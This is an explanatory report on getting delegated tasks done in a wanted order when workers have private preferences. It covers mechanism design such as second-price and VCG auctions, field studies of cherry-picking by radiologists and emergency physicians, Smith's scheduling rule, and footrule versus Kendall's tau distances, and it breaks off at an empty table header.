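# Getting tasks done in the right order when the people doing them have their own priorities

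## The principal, the agents and their task orders

Task delegation with private ordering preferences is a problem in the economics of incentives. One party, whom economists call the principal, has several tasks and wants them done in a certain order. The people who could do the work, called agents, would each prefer some other order, and only they know which. Ross (1973) used these terms for any relationship, including employment, in which one party acts for another in some domain of decisions. By convention the principal is "she" and an agent is "he".

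A software firm's support desk has four emails waiting. Email 1 reports an outage at a large customer. Email 2 is a question about an invoice, which takes two minutes to answer. Email 3 is a long and muddled bug report, and email 4 is a friendly suggestion for a new feature. The firm wants replies in that order. A worker who is free to choose may well answer the invoice question first because it is quick, and put off the bug report for as long as he can.

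Support managers call this cherry-picking. In an advice column from Help Scout, which sells support software, the word describes staff who browse a busy inbox for conversations they can resolve more simply or quickly, while customers with complex or unclear questions wait. Daniel21 (2025) posted the question *How to avoid cherry picking from the Agent homepage* on the user forum of Zendesk, another support product. A Zendesk employee suggested a mode in which staff press a Play button to work through the tickets.

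Taking the choice away like that may work where the firm controls the queue, but often the firm doesn't. *Mechanism Design for Task Delegation to Agents with Private Ordering Preferences* (Dobakhshari, Varshney and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a cloud computing provider that has promised its customers a certain quality of service, but passes their jobs to servers belonging to independent businesses. Those businesses work for a fee and may process the jobs in whatever order they like. The provider can only choose among them and pay them. So the principal has to decide whom to choose and whether to pay for the finished work, a promise about the order, or the order she sees at the end.

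### Writing the orders down

An order is easiest to write as a list of positions, where the first number is task 1's place in the sequence, the second is task 2's place, and so on. The firm's *wanted order*, X, is [1,2,3,4]. An agent's *preferred order*, Y, is the one he would follow if nobody gave him a reason to do otherwise. The *realised order*, Z, is the one he actually follows.

It is easy to misread a list of positions as a list of tasks. An agent who does task 3 first, then 1, then 2, then 4 has the list [2,3,1,4], because task 1 comes second, task 2 third and task 3 first. For the orders in the running example the two readings happen to coincide:

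| Who | Positions of tasks 1 to 4 | Sequence of work |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (X) | [1,2,3,4] | outage, invoice, bug report, suggestion |
| Agent A | [2,1,4,3] | invoice, outage, suggestion, bug report |
| Agent B | [2,1,3,4] | invoice, outage, bug report, suggestion |
| Agent C | [4,3,2,1] | suggestion, bug report, invoice, outage |

A is the only agent in an example from Dobakhshari and colleagues. B and C are included because an auction needs competing bidders. B disagrees with the firm about the order of one pair of emails, A about two pairs, and C about every pair.

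Everyone knows X, but each agent's Y is private. The principal observes Z only for the agent she selects, since the others do no work. She never observes any agent's Y, even afterwards.

That last point causes most of the trouble. Suppose the replies go out in the order [1,2,4,3]. The worker may be like A and have given way on the first two emails but kept to his own preference on the last two, or he may have wanted [1,2,4,3] anyway and given way on nothing. The time stamps are the same in both cases, so the firm cannot write a contract that pays a worker for how far he has moved from his preferred order. It can base his pay only on what he and the others report and on the order it sees.

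### What the principal cannot see

*Hidden information*, or adverse selection, occurs when the agent knows something the principal doesn't at the time they make a deal, in this case Y. If the firm offers a flat fee to a worker who says he shares its task order, A, B and C will all say so, and the firm may well end up with C.

*Hidden action*, or moral hazard, means that the principal cannot see what the agent does, or how much effort he makes, once he has the job. At the support desk, she cannot see the effort a worker makes to leave the easy invoice alone while he deals with the outage. His *compliance cost*, h, is the burden on him of departing from his preferred order in this way.

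Dobakhshari and colleagues say that their problem contains both difficulties, though the second label, moral hazard, fits only loosely. In *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026), a firm gives a task to a contractor, pays him only if he succeeds, and cannot see whether he tried. Effort succeeds only with some probability, so a failure may mean idleness or bad luck. Luck plays no part at the support desk. The firm sees the whole realised order, and if it also knew Y and how much a worker minds each departure from it, it could work out the compliance cost exactly, so the effort is hidden only because the worker's preference is hidden. Some moral hazard remains, because the agent picks Z himself after he has the job, and will pick whichever order leaves him best off.

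### What the principal wants from a mechanism

A *mechanism* is a set of rules, fixed in advance, for choosing an agent and deciding what to pay. It is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by misreporting what he privately knows. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced a strong form, in which truthful reporting must be a *dominant strategy*, meaning an agent's best choice whatever the others do (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). A weaker, Bayesian form requires only that truthful reporting be best on average, given what an agent believes about the others. The flat fee meets neither requirement, because C gains by pretending to share the firm's task order.

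A mechanism is *individually rational* if no agent loses by taking part. This condition rules out contracts that consist only of penalties. For example, nobody would want a job at a firm that docked pay for every email handled out of order and offered nothing in return for compliance.

*Social welfare* is the principal's profit before payment, minus the agent's compliance cost. Suppose the finished work is worth $200 to the firm in the order it gets, the worker's compliance cost is $30, and the firm pays him $50. The firm is left with $150 and the worker with $20, for a total of $170. If the firm pays $80 instead, it is left with $120 and the worker with $50, but the total is still $170. In general, if the work is worth S to the principal, the payment is P, and the compliance cost is h, welfare is (S − P) + (P − h) = S − h. The payment cancels out, so it affects welfare only by changing what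 people do. Perfect obedience also needn't be the best outcome. If moving the bug report ahead of the feature suggestion would be worth $10 to the firm and cost the worker $15, welfare is higher when he leaves the two as they are.

The firm can simply ask its workers for their preferred orders, rather than interview them, run trials or haggle, because of a result called the revelation principle. It says that an incentive-compatible mechanism in which people just report their private information can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism. Suppose the firm uses some elaborate selection procedure, and worker A has found his best way of playing it. Now let the firm ask each worker for his taste and then play the old procedure on his behalf, as someone with that taste would have. If A could gain by claiming C's taste, he could also have gained by acting like C in the original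 procedure, but he was already playing it as well as he could. However, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, a mechanism with one good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and the participants may end up in one of those.

### The second-price auction

The best-known rule that makes people report truthfully comes from a simpler problem, in which order doesn't matter and the firm wants one job done by whoever can do it most cheaply. Three contractors could do it, at costs of $50, $70 and $90, and each knows only his own cost. They submit sealed bids. The lowest bidder gets the job, and the firm pays him the *second-lowest* bid. If all three bid their true costs, the $50 contractor wins, is paid $70 and makes a $20 profit.

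No contractor can do better by bidding something other than his true cost. If the $50 contractor bids $60, he still wins and still collects $70. If he bids $75, he loses the job and the $20 profit he would have made. The $70 contractor can win only by bidding below $50, and then he collects $50 for work that costs him $70. In general, let m be the lowest bid among a contractor's rivals and c his own cost. If he wins, he is paid m whatever he bid, so he earns m − c. If he loses, he earns nothing. He therefore wants to win when m is above c and lose when m is below it. Bidding exactly c achieves this for every possible m, so he does not need to know or guess anything about the others.

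Vickrey proposed the rule in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. He analyzed a sale, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In procurement, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Under the more common practice of paying the winner what he bid, the $50 contractor would ask for more than $50 and try to guess how much more he could get. If he asks for too much, the job goes to someone with higher costs. Vickrey considered the removal of this guesswork one of the main advantages of his rule.

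He also asked whether paying the winner the third-lowest bid would work even better, and found that it would not. Under that rule, the $70 contractor in the example above could bid $40, win, and collect $90. Bidding truthfully would no longer be his best choice, and the wrong contractor might get the job.

The argument assumes that the contractors don't collude and that the firm doesn't plant bids. Before the bidding, the $50 contractor could pay the $70 contractor to stay out, which would raise the price from $70 to $90 and give the pair an extra $20 to share. If the firm can read the bids before it announces the price, it can add a fake bid of $51 and pay $51 instead of $70. Vickrey suggested preventing planted bids by having a trustworthy third party collect all the bids and release them together, but he conceded that bribery among bidders would be a serious drawback if nobody could prevent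 it.

### Paying each agent for his effect on the others

Vickrey's auction is one of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found the general form in the early 1970s while working on other problems. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered the head of a conglomerate who needs pay rules that lead its unit managers to report accurately and decide well. VCG mechanisms charge or pay each person for the effect their presence has on everyone else. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design (2025)* describes the version for buyers, in which VCG charges each agent for the harm she does to the others.

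In the procurement example, if the $50 contractor were absent, someone else would have to do the job at a cost of $70. When he does it, the others bear no cost, so his presence saves them $70, and he is paid that amount. Removing the $90 contractor would change nothing for anyone, so that contractor receives nothing. The winner's own cost is $50, so he keeps $20, which is also the amount by which his presence lowers the total cost of the job. Because his private gain equals the common gain, he has no reason to distort the choice.

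The same principle applies to public projects. Suppose three neighbours each value a bridge at $40, and it costs $100. Under the simplest Clarke-Groves rule, they build it if their reported values add up to more than the cost, and each pays the cost minus what the *others* say it is worth to them. Here each pays $100 − $80 = $20. Again, nobody's report affects their own price. But the three payments total $60, which is $40 less than the bridge costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says the mechanism's main drawback is that the money generally doesn't balance. In procurement, the principal covers the difference, paying $70 for a job that costs $50.

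The $50 contractor has only one job to do once he wins, but a support-desk worker who wins four emails can answer them in any of 24 orders. A payment that depends only on the bids gives the worker no reason to choose the firm's preferred order. Dobakhshari and colleagues therefore use a VCG-style auction to choose the agent but make his pay depend on Z as well.

### Where the problem comes from

The problem grew out of research on overloaded inboxes. *Queuing Approaches to Principal-Agent Communication under Information Overload* (Sharma, Jagannathan and Varshney, 2016) modelled an inbox as a priority queue. As emails arrive, the worker always deals with the one he ranks highest, breaking off what he is doing if a higher-ranked one comes in. Earlier studies gave reason to think that people work this way. They had found that people open an email when its subject line makes them curious, and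 that reply times have a heavy tail, with far more very long delays than standard queue models predict.

In their model, each email has one score for its importance to the sender and another for its interest to the worker, and the worker ranks his emails by a weighted mix of the two. The firm can shift the weights by offering an incentive, and it can use the model to calculate its loss from misordered emails. But the worker simply follows the formula, without bidding or misrepresenting his interests to get a better deal.

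Varshney then worked with Dobakhshari and Gupta on the case where the agent chooses the realised order for his own benefit. They presented a first version, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to a Task Delegation Problem* (Dobakhshari, Varshney and Gupta, 2017), at the Asilomar signal-processing conference in October 2017. In that version one winner takes all the tasks, and they described dividing the tasks among several agents as a significantly harder problem. Their longer paper addresses that problem.

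### Whose jobs are they?

The large literature on multi-agent scheduling is mostly about a different problem, despite its name. *Scheduling Problems with Two Competing Agents* (Agnetis, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2004) studies two agents who share a machine, each with his own set of jobs. Each cares only about when his own jobs finish. Say one agent has a single job of three hours and the other a single job of one hour. If the long job goes first, the jobs finish at hours 3 and 4. If the short one goes first, it finishes at hour 1 and the long one at hour 4. Neither schedule is better for both agents, so they have something to negotiate over. The researcher's task is to find all the schedules that can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other, or to find the best schedule for one agent that keeps the other's completion times within a set limit. This can be hard even though neither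 agent hides anything. When each agent wants the lowest total of completion times for his own jobs, the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every large case.

A support worker cares about the order of the tasks because he has to do them. He doesn't own the emails and gains nothing when the outage ends an hour sooner. The firm already knows the order it wants, so it has no schedule to compute, but it has to get someone else to follow that order.

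Dobakhshari and colleagues overstate the gap in earlier scheduling research when they write that it considers neither private information nor incentives. The survey in Agnetis and colleagues already describes auctions for time slots on a machine, and work on whether rules for ordering a queue are incentive compatible. But that research deals with the incentives of people who want their own jobs served. The 2017 problem is new because the person who does the serving has private preferences.

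Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, studies a related delegation problem, in which a hospital wants to assign cases to the doctors who handle them best, but the doctors have private preferences about which cases they get. Each doctor has a right to keep his existing assignment, and in the main model the hospital cannot pay him to change it, so it has to offer him a menu of trades. The model does not include the order in which a doctor works through his cases.

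## Finding out how agents order work when the choice is theirs

If an employer wants tasks done in a certain order but neither rewards nor enforces it, workers' actual order should be close to the one they prefer. Hospitals and radiology firms are good places to study this because their computers log who picked up each case and when.

### What workers pick first

Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million diagnoses at a firm that reads X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. A central system assigned the images at random to doctors, who each worked alone through their own queue. The firm's implicit policy was that doctors should take cases in the order they arrived, but according to Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage*, they departed from it more than 42% of the time.

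The doctors tended to batch similar cases, for instance by reading all the chest X-rays together, or to start with whatever they expected to finish fastest. They departed from the assigned order more often when the queue was longer or more varied, and when they had more experience. Torres (2017), in *We are all terrible at managing our own time, scientists prove*, reports that the likelihood of a departure rose by 18.4% with each year at the firm.

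Emergency physicians are more likely to pick easy cases when they are busy. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Kouchaki and colleagues (2017) studied two years of records from a hospital on the US East Coast, covering more than 90,000 patient visits. A triage nurse there rates each new patient, and the physicians then pick from a shared list. For each extra patient in a physician's care, the odds that his next pick would be a low-acuity (less serious) patient rose by 18%. A physician who would otherwise pick such a patient 20 times in 100 would do so about 23 times with one more patient in his care.

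Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, found much the same thing among people hired online to fill mock grocery orders of one, three or ten items. A banner announced each new order that came in while they worked. Just after a new order arrived, workers were more than twice as likely to pull an easy order out of turn. Money doesn't seem to fully explain this kind of behaviour. Kagan cites a 2020 experiment by Rusou and colleagues in which people tended to choose small jobs even when large ones paid more for the time they took.

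### What the choosing costs

It is hard to tell from raw logs whether picking out of turn slows doctors down, because a doctor may skip ahead when he is tired or pick cases that would have been slow in any order. Ibanez and colleagues used the random assignment to solve this problem. By luck, some queues contain a quick case further down, or one that resembles the case the doctor has just read. Doctors are more likely to depart from the queue when they have such a case, but its presence shouldn't otherwise affect how long the chosen case takes to read. The method, called instrumental variables, uses only the departures that this luck helps to predict.

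In an early version of the results, departing from the assigned order added 13% to the time per case. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' calculation that without these departures the firm would have saved 2,494 hours a year, or nearly seven hours a day, and made 3% more profit.

The table below gives a finer breakdown for a doctor with little experience by adding up the coefficients in the online appendix. The baseline is a case of the same type, with the same number of images, that he reads in its turn and that is neither the quickest in the queue nor the same type as the case he read just before.

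| The next case is... | Reading time if it was next in the queue | Reading time if he picked it out of turn |
|---|---|---|
| neither quickest nor a repeat | baseline | 9% longer |
| the quickest in the queue | 2% longer | 15% longer |
| the same type as the last one | 1% shorter | 6% longer |

The bottom row shows why batching speeds the doctor up when it happens by chance but slows him down when he does it on purpose. If two chest X-rays happen to come up one after the other, he reads the second slightly faster because he has just read one like it. If he goes looking for the second one, repetition still cuts his time by nearly 3%, but leaving the queue adds 9%. The search itself is the most likely reason. Ibáñez told Quartz that looking through the queue and deciding what to do next takes a long time, even if it doesn't feel that way.

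In the middle row, a quick case taken out of turn is still quick compared with others in the queue, but it takes 15% longer than the same sort of case would have taken in its turn. The case after it also takes about 3% longer.

Kagan's experiment fits the search explanation. The screen showed the size of every grocery order, so workers could compare them at a glance. Workers who chose their own sequence were on average no slower than those who had to follow a fixed one.

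Dobakhshari and colleagues treat an agent's preferred order as a taste, so departing from it makes him worse off. But a doctor who earns by the case and skips around his queue to get more done is making a mistake, because following the firm's order would pay him better. Telling him so might be cheaper than paying him to comply. Experience doesn't seem to correct the mistake, if it is one. *Discretionary Task Ordering* reports that doctors lose less time per departure as they gain experience, but they also depart more often. Workers may also misjudge which order they would find more comfortable. The business school NEOMA (2025) describes a study, co-authored by its professor Zhaodong Qiu, which found that starting the day with the most onerous tasks improved employees' quality of life at work and their engagement.

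### Easy patients now, hard ones later

In the emergency department, picking an easy patient speeds things up at first. KC and colleagues measured the time from pickup to discharge, which averaged 3.2 hours. They estimated that when a physician had an average workload of 4.3 patients, this time was about 46% shorter for a low-acuity patient than for a sicker one. This is hardly a gain in efficiency, because the sicker patients still have to be treated.

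To study the longer run, the researchers ranked physicians by how strongly they turned to easy patients under load, and split them at the median. The half with the stronger habit took 5.6% longer per patient, adjusted for the difficulty of the cases. They also earned the hospital 0.29 fewer relative value units per patient, against an average of 5.15. US insurers use these units to price a physician's work. The habit's one benefit was that service times varied less.

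*Task Selection and Workload*, as published in *Management Science* in 2020, uses six years of data and reports less favourable results for choosing easy patients. Physicians who favoured them saw more patients per shift, but their output was lower than other physicians' once the researchers adjusted for complexity. Treating easy patients was also associated with less improvement in speed over time, perhaps because physicians learn more from hard ones.

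Other papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's four authors, have come under investigation, so it matters who handled the data. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, has posted unvetted answers from the other three. All three say Gino was not involved in collecting the hospital data, and Bradley Staats adds that she did not analyse or review them either. She was responsible for a laboratory study in the same paper, and none of the three ever had its raw data.

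The laboratory study was supposed to explain why busy people choose easy tasks, but its explanation changed between versions. The 2017 version attributed the choice to the good feeling of finishing something and found no support for a sense of progress as the cause. The 2020 version attributed it to fatigue together with a sense of progress. It seems best to set both explanations aside and keep the hospital findings, which don't depend on them.

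The hospital findings are also limited because nobody assigned the habit to physicians at random. The 5.6% gap may exist only because slower physicians prefer easy patients.

In Kagan's study, among workers who chose freely, those who pulled easy orders forward made more errors. But each worker made no more errors when he took easy orders first than when he didn't, so the link comes from differences between workers. Another 111 workers had to commit to a sequence before each round, and those who chose easy-first still made more errors, so the preference isn't just a reaction to pressure. Of the personality traits Kagan measured, only a liking for risk clearly predicted a preference for easy orders.

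Kagan then required some workers to do the easy orders first. They made about 30% fewer errors than either workers who chose their own sequence or those who had to take orders as they arrived. Most of the improvement came from the weaker workers, who seem to do better when the work gets harder gradually. So doing easy orders first is associated with more errors when workers choose to do it and fewer when the firm requires it.

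The result comes from half an hour of picking groceries, so it may not hold for work such as treating patients, who can get sicker while they wait. But it should interest a firm that selects workers by how closely their preferred order matches its own. If the firm wants work done in order of arrival, it may also get careful workers. A firm that wants easy jobs done first may be selecting careless workers, so it would do better to hire for accuracy and impose the order.

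### When the pay favours the wrong cases

Paying workers per task gives them a reason unrelated to taste to prefer some tasks, which changes what we can learn from the logs. Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues (2023), in *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*, studied radiologists who work from home and choose scans from a common pool. The radiologists earn a set amount for each scan, however long it takes. The data covered more than 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals, read by 115 radiologists.

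The amounts depend on relative value units, each worth $33.59 in 2022. Suppose two scans are worth one unit each, but one takes five minutes to read and the other ten. The first pays $6.72 a minute and the second $3.36. A radiologist who cares about money will take the first, even if the hospital has marked the second as more urgent.

Hospitals on the platform used four priority classes. "Hyperacute" means that a life is in danger. "Stat" scans, which made up almost two-thirds of the total, are for conditions that are acute but not life-threatening. "Expedited" scans are no more medically urgent than "routine" ones, but they affect how the hospital runs. For example, a patient may be unable to go home and free a bed until someone has read the scan.

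The expedited class had the highest percentage of delayed scans. In West Virginia University's announcement, Quiroga says the delays "could be quite large" but gives no figure. He also stresses that radiologists did not appear to be delaying medically urgent scans.

Lagzi and colleagues found that low-priority scans came back sooner when they paid more relative to the work involved. Among high-priority scans, those that required more work took longer. When the pool held many well-paid, low-priority scans, higher-priority scans waited longer and were more likely to miss their targets. A hospital that marks its scans correctly can therefore still face delays, because its place in the queue depends partly on what other hospitals have put into the pool.

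The direct way to deal with this is to correct the unit values so they reflect the time and effort each scan takes, but Quiroga thinks that would be very costly. He suggests that the platform instead hide some well-paid routine scans when their deadlines are far off and expedited scans are close to theirs. He expects this to cost essentially nothing, and says the radiologists wouldn't see it happening.

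If a worklist hides the attractive scans, radiologists might notice after a while, and they could learn to wait for them. In Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists*, a speaker named Bergey describes similar waiting when an unpopular case blocks a list. Nobody touches the case, and when someone finally takes it, five other radiologists immediately grab the next five because they had all been waiting for it to go. It is hard to prove that someone is waiting.

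### When the worker knows something the planner doesn't

Workers are sometimes right to depart from the order the principal wants, although so far every departure has counted as a loss. It does in the model of Dobakhshari and colleagues, where the principal's profit falls as the actual order moves away from the wanted one. KC and colleagues cite research by van Donselaar and colleagues on supermarket managers who recognised problems with the company's automatic stock orders and improved results by overriding them. Those managers were deciding how much to order, not which task to do first, but the same reasoning applies. Drivers likewise leave a recommended route when what they see on the road doesn't match what the app shows, as *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) found in a study with participants mostly from the Philippines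 and Japan.

A worker can also learn something from the first task that affects the second. *To Batch or Not to Batch* (Jameson, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) examines about 43,000 emergency visits at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Some physicians there tend to order several tests at once, while others order one and see the result before deciding on the next. The hospital assigns patients to physicians by rotation, so both groups see similar patients.

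Patients of the physicians who batched tests stayed 263 minutes on average, against 243 for the others, and 52% of them had an X-ray, against 43%. Almost the same share came back within 72 hours (3.5% and 3.7%), so the extra tests did not improve the researchers' only measure of quality. Among patients who had two or more tests, the length of stay hardly differed. Not batching saved time mainly for patients whose first result made a second test unnecessary. Jameson and Huckman (2025) report the same pattern from two large emergency departments, where being assigned to a batcher caused a longer stay and more imaging.

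A task order fixed in advance can't take account of what workers learn as they go. At the support desk, a worker who has just dealt with the outage may realise that the muddled bug report describes the same fault, and answer it in a minute while he still has the details in mind. If the firm wanted the invoice question answered second, its log will record this as a departure from the set order.

It is less clear how common such cases are. The radiologists lost time on average, so well-informed departures can't have been the norm among them, at least judged by speed. But Kagan found that a fixed order slowed down the ablest workers, particularly when it was the order of arrival, which suggests that they had been using their freedom well. A blanket rule may therefore reduce productivity most among a firm's best workers. According to Zipkin's *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*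 (2017), Ibanez and colleagues instead recommend asking workers why they depart from the schedule and testing which departures are productive.

### Working out a preferred order from the logs

A firm that wants to estimate its workers' preferred orders can adapt the method that KC and colleagues used on physicians.

1. For every pick in the log, use the time stamps to rebuild the list of tasks that were waiting at that moment. A pick from a list of one reveals nothing.
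2. Describe each waiting task by what the worker could see before he chose, such as its likely length, its urgency and how long it had been waiting.
3. Estimate how much weight each worker gives to each feature.
4. Use the weights to score a new set of tasks, and rank them.

The third step usually uses a logit model, which gives each task j a score uⱼ. The probability that the worker picks task j is exp(uⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all waiting tasks. The estimated weights in the score are those that make the picks in the log most likely.

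Suppose the firm finds that a support worker's score for an email falls by 0.1 for each minute it is likely to take, and rises by 1.2 if it is urgent. The invoice question takes 2 minutes, the suggestion 5, the outage 15 and the bug report 40, and only the outage is urgent. The scores are −0.2 for the invoice, −0.3 for the outage, −0.5 for the suggestion and −4 for the bug report. Ranking the emails from highest score to lowest gives agent A's order, [2,1,4,3]. But the model gives the invoice only a 37% chance of being picked first, with 34% for the outage and 28% for the suggestion. The firm can be confident that this worker will leave the bug report until last, but the order of the other three is much less certain.

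The firm could also ask workers what they prefer. *Eliciting Worker Preference for Task Completion* (2018) describes an experiment with 58 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Workers' own rankings of task features were much better predictors of which tasks they would complete than preferences inferred from their behaviour. Asking works as long as workers have no reason to lie. Once the firm uses the answers to decide who gets the job, agent C will claim to share its order, just as he did when it offered a flat fee. Logs are harder to fake, but a worker who learns that the firm will use his picks today to set his pay next year may start to pick differently.

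Even with honest workers, urgency is a confounder because it often goes together with task length. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study by Drake and colleagues in which turnaround times in 2024 rose by 49% for ultrasound and 35% for X-rays, but by only 12% for CT and 4.5% for MRI. Radiologists were apparently giving priority to CT and MRI. The researchers suggest that they did so partly because those scans earn more units, and partly because cancer and surgery patients need their results before their next appointment. A log of which scan came first is not enough to separate these two motives.

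The same thing can happen at the support desk. If urgent emails tend to be quick to answer, a conscientious worker who always takes the urgent ones first will seem to avoid long ones. The firm has to compare his picks among emails that are equally urgent but take different amounts of time, and someone other than the worker has to rate the urgency, as the triage nurse did at the hospital. The firm should estimate how long an email will take from other workers' times on similar emails, because a worker's own times depend partly on the order he chose.

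## Setting the wanted order and measuring departures from it

A worker's preferred order matters to the firm only in how it compares with the order the firm wants. So far this report has assumed that the firm wants [1,2,3,4], and Dobakhshari and colleagues also take the wanted order as given. But a firm can often calculate it from how long each task takes and how much it costs to leave that task waiting.

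### Which task should come first

Suppose task j takes pⱼ minutes, and each minute it stays unfinished costs the firm wⱼ dollars. We call wⱼ the task's *weight*. If the worker finishes the task at minute Cⱼ, the wait has cost the firm wⱼCⱼ dollars. The firm wants the order that minimizes the total cost across all tasks.

If two neighbouring tasks in any order, i and then j, are swapped, all the other tasks finish when they did before, because the pair fills the same stretch of time either way. Task i now finishes pⱼ minutes later, which costs wᵢpⱼ, and task j finishes pᵢ minutes earlier, which saves wⱼpᵢ. The swap saves money if wⱼpᵢ is greater than wᵢpⱼ, which means that task j has the higher weight per minute (wⱼ/pⱼ > wᵢ/pᵢ). The firm can keep gaining from such swaps until the tasks go from the highest weight per minute to the lowest. This is *Smith's rule*. Ayalon and Cohen (2026), in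 *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, prove it in the same way, and the same swaps show that the reverse order is the most expensive.

For example, say four tasks take an hour each and have weights of $8, $4, $2 and $1 an hour. In the wanted order, they cost 8×1 + 4×2 + 2×3 + 1×4 = $26. If the worker swaps the first two, the total is $30. If he swaps the last two instead, it is $27. When tasks are equally long, swapping two neighbours costs the difference between their weights.

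The emails at the support desk are not equally long. In the earlier example, the outage took 15 minutes and the invoice question 2, so the firm is right to put the outage first only if a minute's delay costs at least 7.5 times as much for the outage as for the invoice. Suppose the figures are $6 and $1. Then doing the outage first costs 6×15 + 1×17 = $107, and doing the invoice first costs 1×2 + 6×17 = $104. Agents A and B, who both want to start with the invoice, would be doing what the firm ought to want. A firm that ranks emails by urgency alone, without looking at how long they take, may end up paying its workers to follow a worse order than their own. (A radiologist who goes for the scan that pays most per minute also follows Smith's rule, but with his own fees as the weights.)

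The rule assumes that all the tasks are available at the start, that one person does them, and that each minute of delay costs as much as the last. If a customer will cancel unless he hears back by noon, the cost jumps at noon and the rule may give the wrong order. Ayalon and Cohen cite a classical result that when several workers take tasks from the same list, the total cost under the rule can be up to about 21% above the lowest possible, even if the firm knows exactly how long each task takes.

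The firm usually has to guess how long each task will take. Three equally urgent tasks might each look like an hour's work when one of them really takes four hours. If that one goes first, the tasks finish at hours 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 15. If it goes last, they finish at hours 1, 2 and 6, for a total of 9. Ayalon and Cohen bounded the harm from such errors using α, the largest factor by which the firm underestimates any task multiplied by the largest factor by which it overestimates one. For a single worker who finishes each task before starting the next, following Smith's rule with the estimated times gives a total, weighted by urgency, of at most √α times the lowest possible. If every estimate is between half and double the true time, α is at most 4, so the total is at most twice the lowest possible. No other deterministic rule can guarantee a better ratio, even if it uses α.

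The firm may find it harder to estimate the weights than the durations, since it can time an email but has to guess what an angry customer will cost it. The same bound holds for errors in the weights when the durations are right, because the total stays the same if we swap each task's weight with its duration and reverse the order. Each pair of tasks adds to the total the duration of the earlier task times the weight of the later one.

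### When hidden effort changes the order

Smith's rule also assumes that a task gets done once somebody starts it. In research projects, for example, tasks can fail, and because of moral hazard the principal has to pay for success to get any effort. The best order then depends on what these payments cost her.

Agastya, Bag and Pepito (2016), in *Task ordering in incentives under externalities*, studied a team project with two tasks whose outcomes everyone can observe. They found that if the tasks are independent, the principal should put the more *essential* one first. A task is more essential if its failure reduces the project's chance of success by a greater percentage from a cutoff level specific to that task. Suppose the cutoff is 80% for both tasks. If failure of task 1 would lower the chance to 20% and failure of task 2 would lower it to 60%, the reductions are 75% and 25%, so task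 1 is more essential. The more essential task may or may not be the riskier one. When the tasks affect each other, a task with a much higher impact can come early even if it is less essential.

Agastya and Birulin (2021), in *Optimal Scheduling under Adverse Selection & Hidden Actions*, allow any number of tasks, each done by a different specialist who privately knows his cost of effort. They define "more essential" differently, as having a higher expected benefit. In their main case every task loses money on its own, but the principal accepts the losses because she gets a large bonus if all the tasks succeed, and she stops at the first failure.

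Swapping neighbouring tasks works here too. Let fᵢ, which is negative, be the expected benefit of task i minus the expected pay, and let qᵢ be its chance of success. Doing i before j yields fᵢ + qᵢfⱼ, because she only goes on to j if i succeeds. The other order yields fⱼ + qⱼfᵢ, so the task with the higher value of f/(1 − q) should go first. Suppose two tasks each lose $10, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expected loss is 10 + 0.9×10 = $19 if the safe task goes first and 10 + 0.5×10 = $15 if the risky one does. The chance of getting the bonus is 45% either way, so she should do the risky task first and find out early whether the project is going to fail.

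Agents' private knowledge of their costs can reverse the order of the tasks. To get honest reports, the principal has to pay agents more than their costs, and Agastya and Birulin show that she should order the tasks as if each agent had a higher "virtual" cost. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between $20 and $40, an agent whose true cost is c has a virtual cost of 2c − 20. Suppose task 1 succeeds half the time and its agent's cost is $30, while task 2 succeeds 80% of the time and its agent's cost is $20. Both have an expected benefit of $10. If the principal knew the costs, the index f/(1 − q) would be −40 for task 1 and −50 for task 2, so task 1 would go first. With virtual costs of $40 and $20, the indices are −60 and −50, so task 2 goes first.

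In projects like these, the principal has to consider pay while she settles the wanted order. At the support desk she can settle the order first, because any worker who sits down to answer an email will get it answered.

### Two ways to measure distance

To select the worker whose preferred order is closest to its own, the firm must measure how far apart two orders are. Dobakhshari and colleagues use the *footrule distance*, which adds up how many places each task has moved. Agent A's order is [2,1,4,3], so his distance from the firm's order, [1,2,3,4], is |1−2| + |2−1| + |3−4| + |4−3| = 4. This is his initial misalignment, θ. For B, with [2,1,3,4], θ is 2, and for C, with [4,3,2,1], θ is 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8.

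The other common measure is *Kendall's tau*, which counts the pairs of tasks that the two orders rank in opposite order. It is 2 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C. It is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent tasks that turns one order into the other.

Each of those swaps moves two tasks by one place, so it changes the footrule by at most 2, and the footrule can't be more than twice tau. Diaconis and Graham proved that it can't be less than tau either. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, state both bounds as tau ≤ footrule ≤ 2 × tau and note that neither can be improved.

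Dobakhshari and colleagues defend their choice partly by saying that the footrule is equivalent to Kendall's tau. The two are equivalent in the sense that each is within a constant factor of the other, but a factor of two is enough to change who gets the job. Suppose two other workers, D and E, are competing. D's preferred order is [4,2,3,1], which swaps the first and last emails and leaves the middle two alone. E's is [3,4,1,2], which puts the last two emails before the first two. D wins under the footrule, with 6 to E's 8, but E wins under tau, with 4 to D's 5.

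The table compares both measures with what the firm loses if a worker follows the order shown. In this example, the emails take an hour each and have weights of $8, $4, $2 and $1.

| Order | Footrule | Kendall's tau | Extra cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
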